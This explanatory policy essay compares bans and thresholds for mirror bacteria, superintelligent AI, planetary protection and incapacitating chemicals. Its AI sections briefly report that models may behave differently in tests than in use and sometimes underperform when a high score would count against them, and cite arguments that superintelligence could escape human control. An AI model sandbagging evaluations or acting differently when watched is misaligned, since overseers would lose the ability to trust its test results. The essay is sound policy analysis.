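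The 2024 warning estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years, but this estimate is not independent because one of the guide's co-authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the 2024 warning. A determined effort could be faster. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that spending $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the timeline.

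Some of the people who issued the warning had wanted to build these organisms. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that colleagues had spent years working towards the technology. Founders of a network for building synthetic cells recall in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began developing a mirror cell around 2018. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. The warning is more credible because researchers who give up their own project have little to gain from exaggerating its dangers, but the biology is no more certain as a result.

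### From a warning to a funding rule

The 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar produced a short statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Science reported, according to slides shown at the US National Academies, that no one at the meeting argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed. The National Academies then held a workshop on how to govern the technical milestones that lead to a mirror bacterium, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the warning organise discussions.

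Because so many of these events trace back to the same group, outside assessments matter more than the number of meetings. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which advises the government on genetic engineering, examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, one of whom, David Relman, also signed the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, Ireland reports. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says mirror organisms could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offer few foreseeable benefits, but it relies heavily on the Science paper. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to define red lines before the technology becomes feasible.

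Several funders in the United States said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, said it was disappointing that major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium at once. He called a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life "a simple ask".

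The July 2026 U.S. Government policy went further than a funder's promise, but it mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes and does not name the components that scientists would have to build first. A project to make one of these components would be ineligible only if it met the policy's general test for dangerous research. A reviewer could reasonably decide that a single component does not meet that test when a living mirror cell is still a decade away.

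Since July, there has been more planning than new regulation. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), released on July 31, sets the goal of preventing creation "by anyone, anywhere", with the cooperation of America's competitors. RAND's researchers are assessing how close science is to creating mirror life, who might pursue it and why, and what could stop them. They reject the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear, because knowledge of how to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection would help enforce a ban, but Adamala and colleagues expected that no countermeasure could reverse a release on a global scale.

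### Four premises

The argument for a ban has four premises: mirror bacteria could do extremely severe harm, they would bring little benefit, the work is early enough to stop with little disruption, and regulators can distinguish the forbidden work from everything else.

A ban on mirror bacteria is worthwhile on expected value if p × L is greater than B, where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and B is the benefit people give up. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss would be $100 trillion and that mirror bacteria would save drug makers $10 billion. The ban is then worthwhile if p is above one in 10,000. If the saving is only $10 million, the threshold falls to one in ten million. Nobody can estimate p, but this matters less when the benefit is small.

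**Severe harm.** The evidence shows that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely one is, and Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain". Zhu argues that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because bacteria also carry complex sugars called glycans. Immune systems use glycans to tell their own cells from foreign ones, and the handedness of glycans varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA. The evidence on antibiotics is firmer, with simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggesting that few existing ones would work on mirror bacteria.

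Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, and the centre has designed experiments that would not advance the technology. Adamala and colleagues likewise say that risk research should not produce mirror bacteria or any key precursor. This limit is prudent, but it restricts what the research can prove. Tests on separate molecules cannot fully show how a whole cell would behave, and the most convincing test would require the organism itself. In the 1970s, Rowe and Martin could test the feared combination of virus and bacterium because they trusted their containment. Critics of mirror bacteria do not trust any containment, so evidence strong enough to lift the ban may be impossible to collect while the ban is in force.

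Banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice few of the benefits of mirror biology. Zhu lists many uses. The body breaks down mirror-image drugs slowly, and dozens are in development for cancer and other diseases. Mirror DNA could store data for long periods, and mirror enzymes might digest plastic. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, also mention stable medicines and data storage, along with new platforms for bioengineering. But nearly all of these are uses for molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. WHO acknowledges that mirror bacteria might serve as factories for such molecules but expects that improved chemical methods could supply enough for medicine. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, told Nature that pursuing mirror life was not worth the risk.

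This premise holds despite Zhu's objections as long as the ban covers only organisms, but it is much weaker for some of the steps towards making them. Since 2016, Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells. Zhu expects a working one to speed up drug discovery drastically, but many biosecurity experts consider it a major step towards mirror life.

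Both sides agree that mirror life is far off, but they draw opposite conclusions. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium contains hundreds to thousands of different components, some of which biologists have yet to characterise. No laboratory can assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu therefore calls limits on basic research premature and compares them to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or gene cloning long before it yielded insulin. Zhu argues that the same logic would also require governments to restrict distant possibilities in chemistry, physics and computer science.

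The comparisons with electricity and gene cloning are weaker than they look. An electrical accident does not reproduce, so engineers could learn from each one. Biologists paused some gene cloning for seven months and still used it to produce human insulin in 1978. A supporter of the ban needs to restrict other fields only if they meet all four premises, and most distant possibilities do not, because they offer substantial benefits.

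Zhu agrees that a ban on creating organisms that endanger health or the environment is uncontroversial. The disagreement is about when to restrict the research leading up to such organisms. Zhu proposes waiting until someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and expects that there would still be time then to regulate mirror cells, with better knowledge. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025) describes a similar proposal by John Evans and four colleagues, who want decision points for evaluating exploratory research instead of an outright ban.

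A checkpoint works only if it leaves governments enough time to agree. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Cuéllar and colleagues recall that six countries resolved in January 1946, when the bomb already existed, to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1970. Waiting may also make agreement harder. In 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, so a ban would not have ended any careers or cancelled any products. After a major success with synthetic cells, companies and laboratories could have a reason to object.

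A ban on creating mirror bacteria would have an unusually clear target, because a mirror bacterium is a self-replicating cell made of mirror-image molecules, and chemists can check a molecule's handedness. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says in a remark repeated by BBC Science Focus that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But banning only the last step would let someone complete every earlier one. Adamala and colleagues therefore also want to prevent the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, without restricting research on individual molecules.

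The mirror ribosome lies between those limits. WHO reports that some scientists treat it as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but told Ireland that it might be acceptable if its makers never put it into a living or synthetic cell. That compromise depends on a promise about future use, which is harder to police than a ban on making the ribosome. Regulators can draw a clear line at the organism, which may be too late, or an earlier line that blocks some useful research. US policy draws the line at the organism. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues wrote that the red lines for enabling research were "not yet clear", and nobody has settled them since.

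### Proposed bans on superintelligent AI

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI.

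Bans on mirror bacteria and on superintelligence would both prohibit a technology before it exists, and they rest on the same four premises. The premise that the technology is at an early stage is already weaker for AI, because several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. The two cases differ most in the technology's expected benefits and in how clearly a ban can define what it prohibits.

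Hardly anyone expects much benefit from mirror bacteria, but many people expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make the world far richer. On the invented scale above, a benefit of $10 trillion would raise the probability needed to justify a ban to one in ten. A supporter of a ban on superintelligence can reply that human extinction would cost far more than $100 trillion, but the case for that ban still depends much more on a contested probability than the case against mirror bacteria does.

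Supporters of a ban answer with a distinction much like the one between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. The Statement on Superintelligence acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and it asks for a prohibition only on superintelligence. If specialised tools can find the drugs, society loses little by forgoing superintelligence. But chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror cell, whereas AI companies often use the same general models for today's useful work and as a foundation for more capable systems. How much of the benefit a ban would preserve depends on what narrower tools can do, which nobody knows.

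Supporters also argue that a benefit counts only if people remain in control to enjoy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that outcome for superintelligence built with anything like current methods. If they are right, the expected benefit is close to zero and superintelligence looks much more like mirror bacteria. People who think control is likely will disagree, so the dispute about benefit depends on the probability of harm. A more modest reply is that the Statement would only delay the benefits until its conditions are met, though the delay would still harm people who are ill now.

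The line is harder to draw for AI because superintelligence is a level of ability, which can't be checked the way a molecule's handedness can. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and the trained model may behave differently in tests than in use. The Act is meant to solve this by also banning precursor traits. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill's drafters, like the regulators of mirror ribosomes, must choose how early to draw the line, but an early line in AI would affect products with an enormous number of users rather than a few laboratories.

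One response is to ban an activity instead of a level of ability. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Even this ban needs a threshold, because AI companies already use their models in research, and a law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do. Yudkowsky and Soares would regulate hardware instead. They suggest that nobody should hold more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, but chip counts measure ability only indirectly. Better algorithms can get more from the same hardware, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

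The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, gives a different answer. He describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. On this view, the exact line matters less because developers carry the burden of proof, as they do under Sachs's version of the precautionary principle. They would still need to know what counts as proof, and the Statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists. AI developers could also face the same circular problem as biologists studying mirror bacteria if the most convincing evidence about how a superintelligent system behaves can come only from building one.

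## Numerical limits and quarantine in space exploration

Planetary protection rules are meant to prevent spacecraft from carrying life from Earth to other worlds or bringing harmful life back. They allow a spacecraft landing on Mars to carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, even though nobody has found life on another planet. Biologists are still arguing about what limits to set on mirror bacteria, but space scientists set theirs in the 1960s, mostly as numbers that engineers could design to.

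### From a treaty clause to a spore count

The legal basis is one sentence in Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Countries exploring other worlds must avoid "harmful contamination" of them and adverse changes on Earth caused by extraterrestrial matter, and must adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The treaty does not define harmful contamination or list any measures.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the detailed rules. In its latest policy, COSPAR (2026) describes them as voluntary and not legally binding, but space agencies enforce them by including them in their own mission requirements. The panel that maintains the policy includes independent scientists and people from the American, European, Chinese and Russian agencies, and COSPAR calls it the only international mechanism set up in response to Article IX.

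The policy sorts missions into five categories by where they are going and what they will do there.

| Category | Missions | Examples of targets | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Io, some asteroids | Brief documentation |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest that contamination is unlikely to spoil for research | Venus, the Moon, Jupiter | More documentation, sometimes a list of organic materials aboard |
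| III | Flybys and orbiters of bodies where contamination could spoil research | Mars, Europa | Clean rooms, limits on accidental impact |
| IV | Landers on those bodies | Mars, Europa | Limits on microbes, sometimes partial sterilisation |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | Mars (restricted), the Moon (unrestricted) | For restricted returns, containment or sterilisation of whatever touched the target |

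A Mars lander that looks for living organisms has to meet a much stricter limit of 30 surface spores, either for the whole lander or for the equipment that handles the samples.

The first four categories mainly protect science. If bacteria from Florida grew on Mars, biologists might never be able to tell whether Mars had life of its own, but nobody on Earth would be hurt. Only Category V deals with a possible catastrophe on Earth, so COSPAR did its most detailed calculations for the lesser danger of contaminating other worlds.

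### One guessed factor

The spore limits grew out of a calculation that Sidney Coleman and Carl Sagan published in 1965. Conley (2022), in *Coleman-Sagan Equation*, gives it as

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

P_c is the probability of contaminating the planet. The other terms are:

- N₀, the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation;
- R, the fraction left after sterilisation;
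- P_S, the chance that a microbe survives the journey;
- P_I, the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface;
- P_R, the chance that a microbe gets out of the spacecraft;
- P_g, the chance that it then grows.

In 1969 COSPAR limited P_c to one in a thousand for each planet, shared among all the countries that sent missions there. As an example with invented figures, suppose one lander may use the whole allowance. It carries 300,000 microbes, a tenth of them survive the journey, the landing is certain, and a tenth of the survivors get out. Without sterilisation, 3,000 living microbes would reach the Martian soil, so P_c is 3,000 × R × P_g. The result then depends on what one assumes about growth.

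| Assumed chance of growth (P_g) | P_c without sterilisation | Sterilisation needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million | None |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 | Kill all but 1 microbe in 300 |
| Certain | Formula gives 3,000 | Kill all but 1 microbe in 3 million |

The last figure is the expected number of microbes that grow rather than a probability, because the formula gives a probability only when the result is small. The spacecraft is the same in every row, but whether engineers have to bake it depends on the guess about growth.

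The table covers a realistic range of opinion. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), published estimates of P_g for Mars varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Engineers could estimate the chance of impact from crash records and the chance of release from models of the spacecraft, but they had little scientific basis for estimating the chance of growth. Because the policy required a number, an expert committee in 1978 reluctantly recommended the first row's value for most of the Martian surface and the second row's value for the polar caps.

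The formula could still produce results far below the limit. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* put the risk at six in a million for each of the two Viking landers, which NASA launched in 1975, but the calculation also needed an estimate of microbial growth.

COSPAR made mission categories the centre of its policy in 1984. In 1992 another expert committee recommended basing the limits for Mars on the cleanliness of the Viking landers, which carried 300,000 spores before NASA heated them and the equivalent of 30 afterwards. Engineers no longer have to argue about the probability of growth, P_g, before every launch, but the policy still includes a guess at it. The National Research Council points out that combining a fixed level of cleanliness with a limit on contamination implies some value of P_g.

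The spore count is itself a proxy. Technicians heat a sample from the spacecraft to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows over the next three days. Culturing can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population, and the heating kills some that might have tolerated radiation in space. Engineers can use the count to check whether they have cleaned one spacecraft as well as another, but it is much less useful for predicting what might grow on Mars.

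For icy moons such as Europa, which has an ocean under its surface, COSPAR still requires the probability of contamination to be less than one in 10,000 over a thousand years. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies rejected this kind of calculation. An earlier worked example for Europa had produced a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, which was under the limit, but it had multiplied factors that overlapped. Radiation on the way to Europa kills many of the same microbes that radiation near Europa would have killed, so counting both reductions in full underestimates the risk. Fouchier's estimate of laboratory risk has a similar weakness. The committee recommended using a series of yes-or-no questions instead, unless scientists could establish the value of every factor and show that the factors were independent.

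Engineers have found a partial way round the problem by relying on the factor they can calculate best, the chance of an accidental impact. Orbits are much easier to predict than the behaviour of bacteria in an alien ocean. For NASA's Europa Clipper, the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) found that sterilisation alone would have to cut the number of microbes by a factor of ten trillion, and that most of the electronics and optics could not survive this. The project therefore set out to show that the spacecraft was very unlikely to hit Europa by accident.

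### The Apollo quarantine

To protect Earth, NASA relied on containment. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that Sagan warned in 1962 of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth. Scientists at a 1964 conference agreed that quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, and that it could at best delay an escape until someone found a countermeasure. NASA spent tens of millions of dollars on the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where it isolated the Apollo 11 crew and their rocks in 1969.

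The astronauts stayed healthy, but the quarantine repeatedly failed. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) uses archival records to document the failures and concludes that the quarantine looked like a success for decades "only because it was not needed". Glove boxes and sterilising equipment cracked, leaked or flooded during inspections and tests. In a rehearsal four months before the landing, containment failed in every laboratory in the building. In the weeks after the crew returned, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, and NASA largely hid the failures from the public.

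Those 24 workers went into quarantine themselves, so the laboratory's second barrier arguably held. But its plans for fires and medical emergencies involved breaking isolation, so an astronaut with a lunar disease could have left for a hospital. The laboratory also could not contain anything that escaped on the way there. The capsule vented air during its descent, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if the Moon had harboured organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

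NASA had considered keeping the capsule sealed until it was aboard a ship, but decided that the astronauts might suffocate or drown. This choice was defensible because lunar life seemed so unlikely, but it contradicted what a NASA official had written in 1965, that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if doing so compromised the mission's weight, budget or schedule. NASA also kept telling the public that it could protect the planet. Kent's complaint about Brookhaven applies here too, since an agency that thinks a risk is worth taking should tell the public so.

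According to a National Academies timeline, NASA decided to end the lunar quarantine in 1971. Samples from the Moon now need no containment.

### Bringing back pieces of Mars

Mars is more likely than the Moon to harbour life, and COSPAR's rules for samples from it are much stricter than the Apollo procedures were. A mission has to "break the chain of contact", so that nothing exposed to Martian dust reaches Earth unless it is sterilised or sealed in. Scientists must then test the samples for life and hazards, or sterilise them, before distributing any. If the container seems to have failed on the way home and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft must not return to Earth. NASA could not have adopted that last rule for Apollo, because the spacecraft carried three people, and a crewed mission to Mars would face the same difficulty. For crewed missions, COSPAR asks for quarantine facilities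 and acknowledges that astronauts working on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems.

The policy sets no maximum probability of releasing Martian material. The best-known figure comes from the European Science Foundation, which proposed in 2012 that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be below one in a million. An earlier draft requirement had used 0.2 micrometres, but viruses and the particles that some bacteria use to pass genes to one another can be much smaller. No known virus is as small as 0.01 micrometres.

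Under this limit, nobody has to make the guess that troubled Coleman and Sagan's successors, about whether Mars has life and whether it would thrive on Earth, because any escaped particle counts as a failure. The limit still depends on the engineers' analysis being right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked some way for the container to fail, and a 1% chance that it fails in that way if they have. After the experience in Houston, 1% does not seem pessimistic, but together these chances would add one in 10,000 to the risk, a hundred times the proposed limit.

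Tests on the samples can only look for signs of life that somebody has thought of. COSPAR acknowledges that a universal test for biological hazards may not be credible before scientists have found evidence of Martian life to study. It also warns about false positives, in which bacteria from Earth contaminate a sample and keep it quarantined unnecessarily.

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples on Mars since 2021, but the United States has no mission to bring them back. The plan was for a rocket to lift them into Mars orbit, where a European spacecraft would pick them up and bring them to Earth. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA ended the project in 2025 after its cost grew to $11 billion. A new team will start looking for cheaper options in January 2027. Its final report is due in winter 2027–28, according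 to *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, 2026). The European Space Agency's next Mars mission, the Rosalind Franklin rover, is due to launch in 2028 but will not bring anything back.

China will therefore probably be the first to bring samples back from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission has reached the prototype stage, according to *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026). It should launch around 2028 and return around 2031, and it aims to collect at least 500 grams. *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026) relays Chinese reports that a laboratory in Hefei will open the samples and assess their biological risks, and that China will follow COSPAR's policy. The laboratory was still being planned in August 2026. The Houston laboratory was built in a hurry to meet a fixed launch date, and inspectors found 140 deficiencies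 in it seven months before Apollo 11. China has more time, but COSPAR's policy is voluntary, so no outside body can delay the mission if the laboratory is not ready.

### Asteroids and messages to the stars

Two other dangers from space have attracted much less regulation. One is the misuse of technology meant to protect the Earth from asteroids. In a 1994 article in Nature, Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to push a threatening asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. An asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of about one in 5,000 per century. If somebody is more likely than that to misuse a deflection system within a century, building the system early makes a large impact more likely. Sagan and Ostro favoured searching for dangerous asteroids but putting off the means to deflect them.

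The comparison weighs a measured rate of impacts against a guess about how likely misuse is. Critics think misuse is very unlikely, because redirecting an asteroid would take years, other countries would probably see it through their telescopes, and a state capable of it could already do terrible damage with missiles. Since 1994, though, surveys have found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids that come near the Earth, and none of these is on course to hit it in the next century. That weakens the case for being ready to deflect large asteroids, but the case is much stronger for smaller ones, which could destroy a city and are mostly undiscovered.

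In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit does not apply to a spacecraft like DART, which carries none. Space agencies discuss deflection in an advisory group that cannot bind them, and COSPAR states that its policy does not cover defence against asteroids.

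The other danger is that a message to extraterrestrials might attract a hostile civilisation. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. In 2017 a private group sent one to a star only 12 light-years away. Supporters of sending messages argue that radio and radar have been giving away our presence for decades. Critics answer that a beam aimed at one star is far easier to detect than this leakage. Astronomers agreed in 1989 that nobody should reply to an alien signal without international consultation, but the agreement is voluntary and does not address unprompted messages.

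Only contamination got detailed rules, probably because those rules suited the people who had to follow them. Scientists looking for life on Mars want a clean lander, because a dirty one could ruin their results. In the 1960s only two countries could send anything there, and both were already negotiating a treaty. Engineers could also count the spores on a lander. The Apollo quarantine supports this explanation, because it protected the public rather than the mission, and NASA relaxed it when it conflicted with the mission. The size of the possible harm does not explain why only contamination got detailed rules, since an asteroid impact or a hostile civilisation could be at least as bad as a Martian microbe.

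Asteroid deflection lacks most of these advantages. Restricting it would also remove a defence against asteroids, and inspectors would have to judge what a spacecraft's owner meant to do with it. Anyone with access to a powerful transmitter can send a message into space, and a regulator could not measure beforehand whether the message was dangerous. Any harm might be centuries away, so today's governments have little reason to act.

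### Numerical thresholds for AI

The equivalent of the spore count in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

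The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so the Llama model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

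The AI thresholds roughly matched the training compute of the largest models of their time, much as the Mars limits matched how clean engineers had managed to get Viking. The AI thresholds were not based on an estimate of the probability of harm, and they will become outdated faster than the Mars limits. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, well under the European threshold. Models can also do better by computing for longer on each answer, which a count of training operations does not include. Nor does the count measure what a model learned, so a compute threshold would not distinguish Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro from an unfiltered version of the same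 size.

The European law allows for some of this. The European Commission can use other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

The leading developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are tied more directly to the danger. These thresholds describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. But the tests for these abilities are proxies too. Answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus, and models sometimes underperform when a high score would count against them, a problem that spore counts on spacecraft don't have.

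One response to an unreliable test is to assume the worse result. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. Similarly, COSPAR's 2026 policy places a mission to an icy world under the stricter categories unless its team can show that contamination is very unlikely.

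Neither type of threshold measures the probability of a catastrophe. For misuse, that probability also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse the model, can get the materials and gets past other defences. For misalignment, it also depends on how the system behaves outside tests. Like the growth of microbes on Mars, these factors have the least evidence behind them, and multiplying guesses about them would give a number with little meaning.

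Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine, because a regulator can know it before training starts, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. The California law combines the two. Developers that exceed the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. But they choose the thresholds for those capabilities themselves and can revise them. A space agency also certifies its own missions, but against limits that it agreed on with rival agencies and independent scientists.

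## Rules based on purpose in neuroscience

Many chemicals and devices that act on the brain have both medical and harmful uses. The same anaesthetic can be used to operate on a patient or to knock out a crowd. Technicians can count the spores on a spacecraft, but they can't test an anaesthetic to find out which use its owner intends. Governments have therefore tried to regulate these chemicals and devices by purpose, allowing or forbidding them according to what people intend to do with them.

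### What people fear from neuroscience

Chemicals that incapacitate people already exist. In the 1960s the US Army stockpiled BZ, a drug that causes delirium, and in 2002 Russian forces used a narcotic gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. Public evidence indicates that China, Israel and Russia have all acquired or developed such weapons since 1997. Using chemicals to steer behaviour has proved much harder. From 1953 the US Central Intelligence Agency secretly gave people LSD and other drugs in a search for mind control. The agency harmed some of them and found no reliable method.

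Some devices can already change mental states. Deep brain stimulation, which sends current through implanted electrodes, eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and has occasionally caused mania or compulsive gambling. Reading mental states is less advanced. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were hearing or imagining. Each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and could defeat the method by thinking about something else. *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), a report on neuroscience and conflict by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, also covers directed-energy weapons that act on the nervous system, which no treaty directly regulated at the time.

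The most speculative fear is that a government could use such tools to stay in power indefinitely. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that technology might remove the weaknesses that ended earlier totalitarian regimes, for example by extending leaders' lives or helping a state select obedient citizens. A cheap and accurate detector of disloyalty would also help such a regime survive. Nobody has built one, and some philosophers think ethicists should not spend their time on possibilities this remote.

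### How the general purpose criterion works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, bans any toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. If the convention had instead banned a list of poisons, chemists could have evaded it by inventing new ones.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, quotes both parts of the treaty's definition in its *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A chemical counts as toxic if it can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation", so a knockout gas counts even if everyone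 exposed to it recovers.

*Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists the four permitted purposes:

- industry, medicine, research and other peaceful uses;
- protection against chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any use of a toxic chemical that it doesn't specifically permit, as Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out. For example, a waterworks may use chlorine, but nobody may put it in a bomb. Police may fire the tear gas CS at rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a weapon in war. In 2024 the OPCW found CS in samples from a front-line trench in Ukraine.

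The test of types and quantities exists because people lie about their intentions. If a ministry says it is making a painkiller for hospitals but holds enough to supply them for several centuries, the quantity casts doubt on its claim.

The law-enforcement purpose is the weak point, because a government can use it to argue that a narcotic gas is lawful police equipment. The treaty does not define law enforcement, and the word "including" suggests that it covers more than riot control. The treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure, and it requires governments to declare which ones they hold. For other law-enforcement uses, it expressly excludes only the chemicals on its strictest list and requires no declaration.

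### The Moscow theatre siege

On October 23, 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on October 26, security forces pumped gas through the ventilation system and stormed the theatre once most of the bombers were unconscious. No bomb went off, and more than 730 hostages got out alive.

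Investigators counted 129 dead hostages by the end of the year, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). The gas killed about 125 of them, or roughly one in seven of all the hostages. Russia never disclosed the gas's formula, even to its own criminal investigators. British government chemists later found carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful relatives of fentanyl, in traces from survivors.

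The court applied the right to life rather than the chemical weapons treaty, and it accepted the decision to use the gas. The hostages were in real and immediate danger, and the gas made an explosion less likely while leaving them a high chance of survival.

The court condemned the rescue. Planners had prepared for blast wounds, so they reinforced the hospitals mostly with surgeons instead of toxicologists. Most medics learned about the gas only at the scene. The mass evacuation started at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, and rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke. Witnesses reported a shortage of naloxone, the main antidote. The court could not establish who had decided what, or when, because officials had destroyed all the crisis team's working papers.

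The siege is a hard case for the general purpose criterion because the stated purpose was believable. Freeing hostages is law enforcement in the ordinary sense, though the raid could also be described as part of the war in Chechnya, and the treaty bans toxic weapons in civil wars too. The remaining test is whether the type and quantity of the chemical suited the stated purpose. Russia told the court that it had based the dose on an average person's reaction, but it kept both the chemical and the dose secret, so nobody can judge whether they suited a rescue. The test is meant to catch false claims about purpose, but it depends on information that the government making the claim can withhold.

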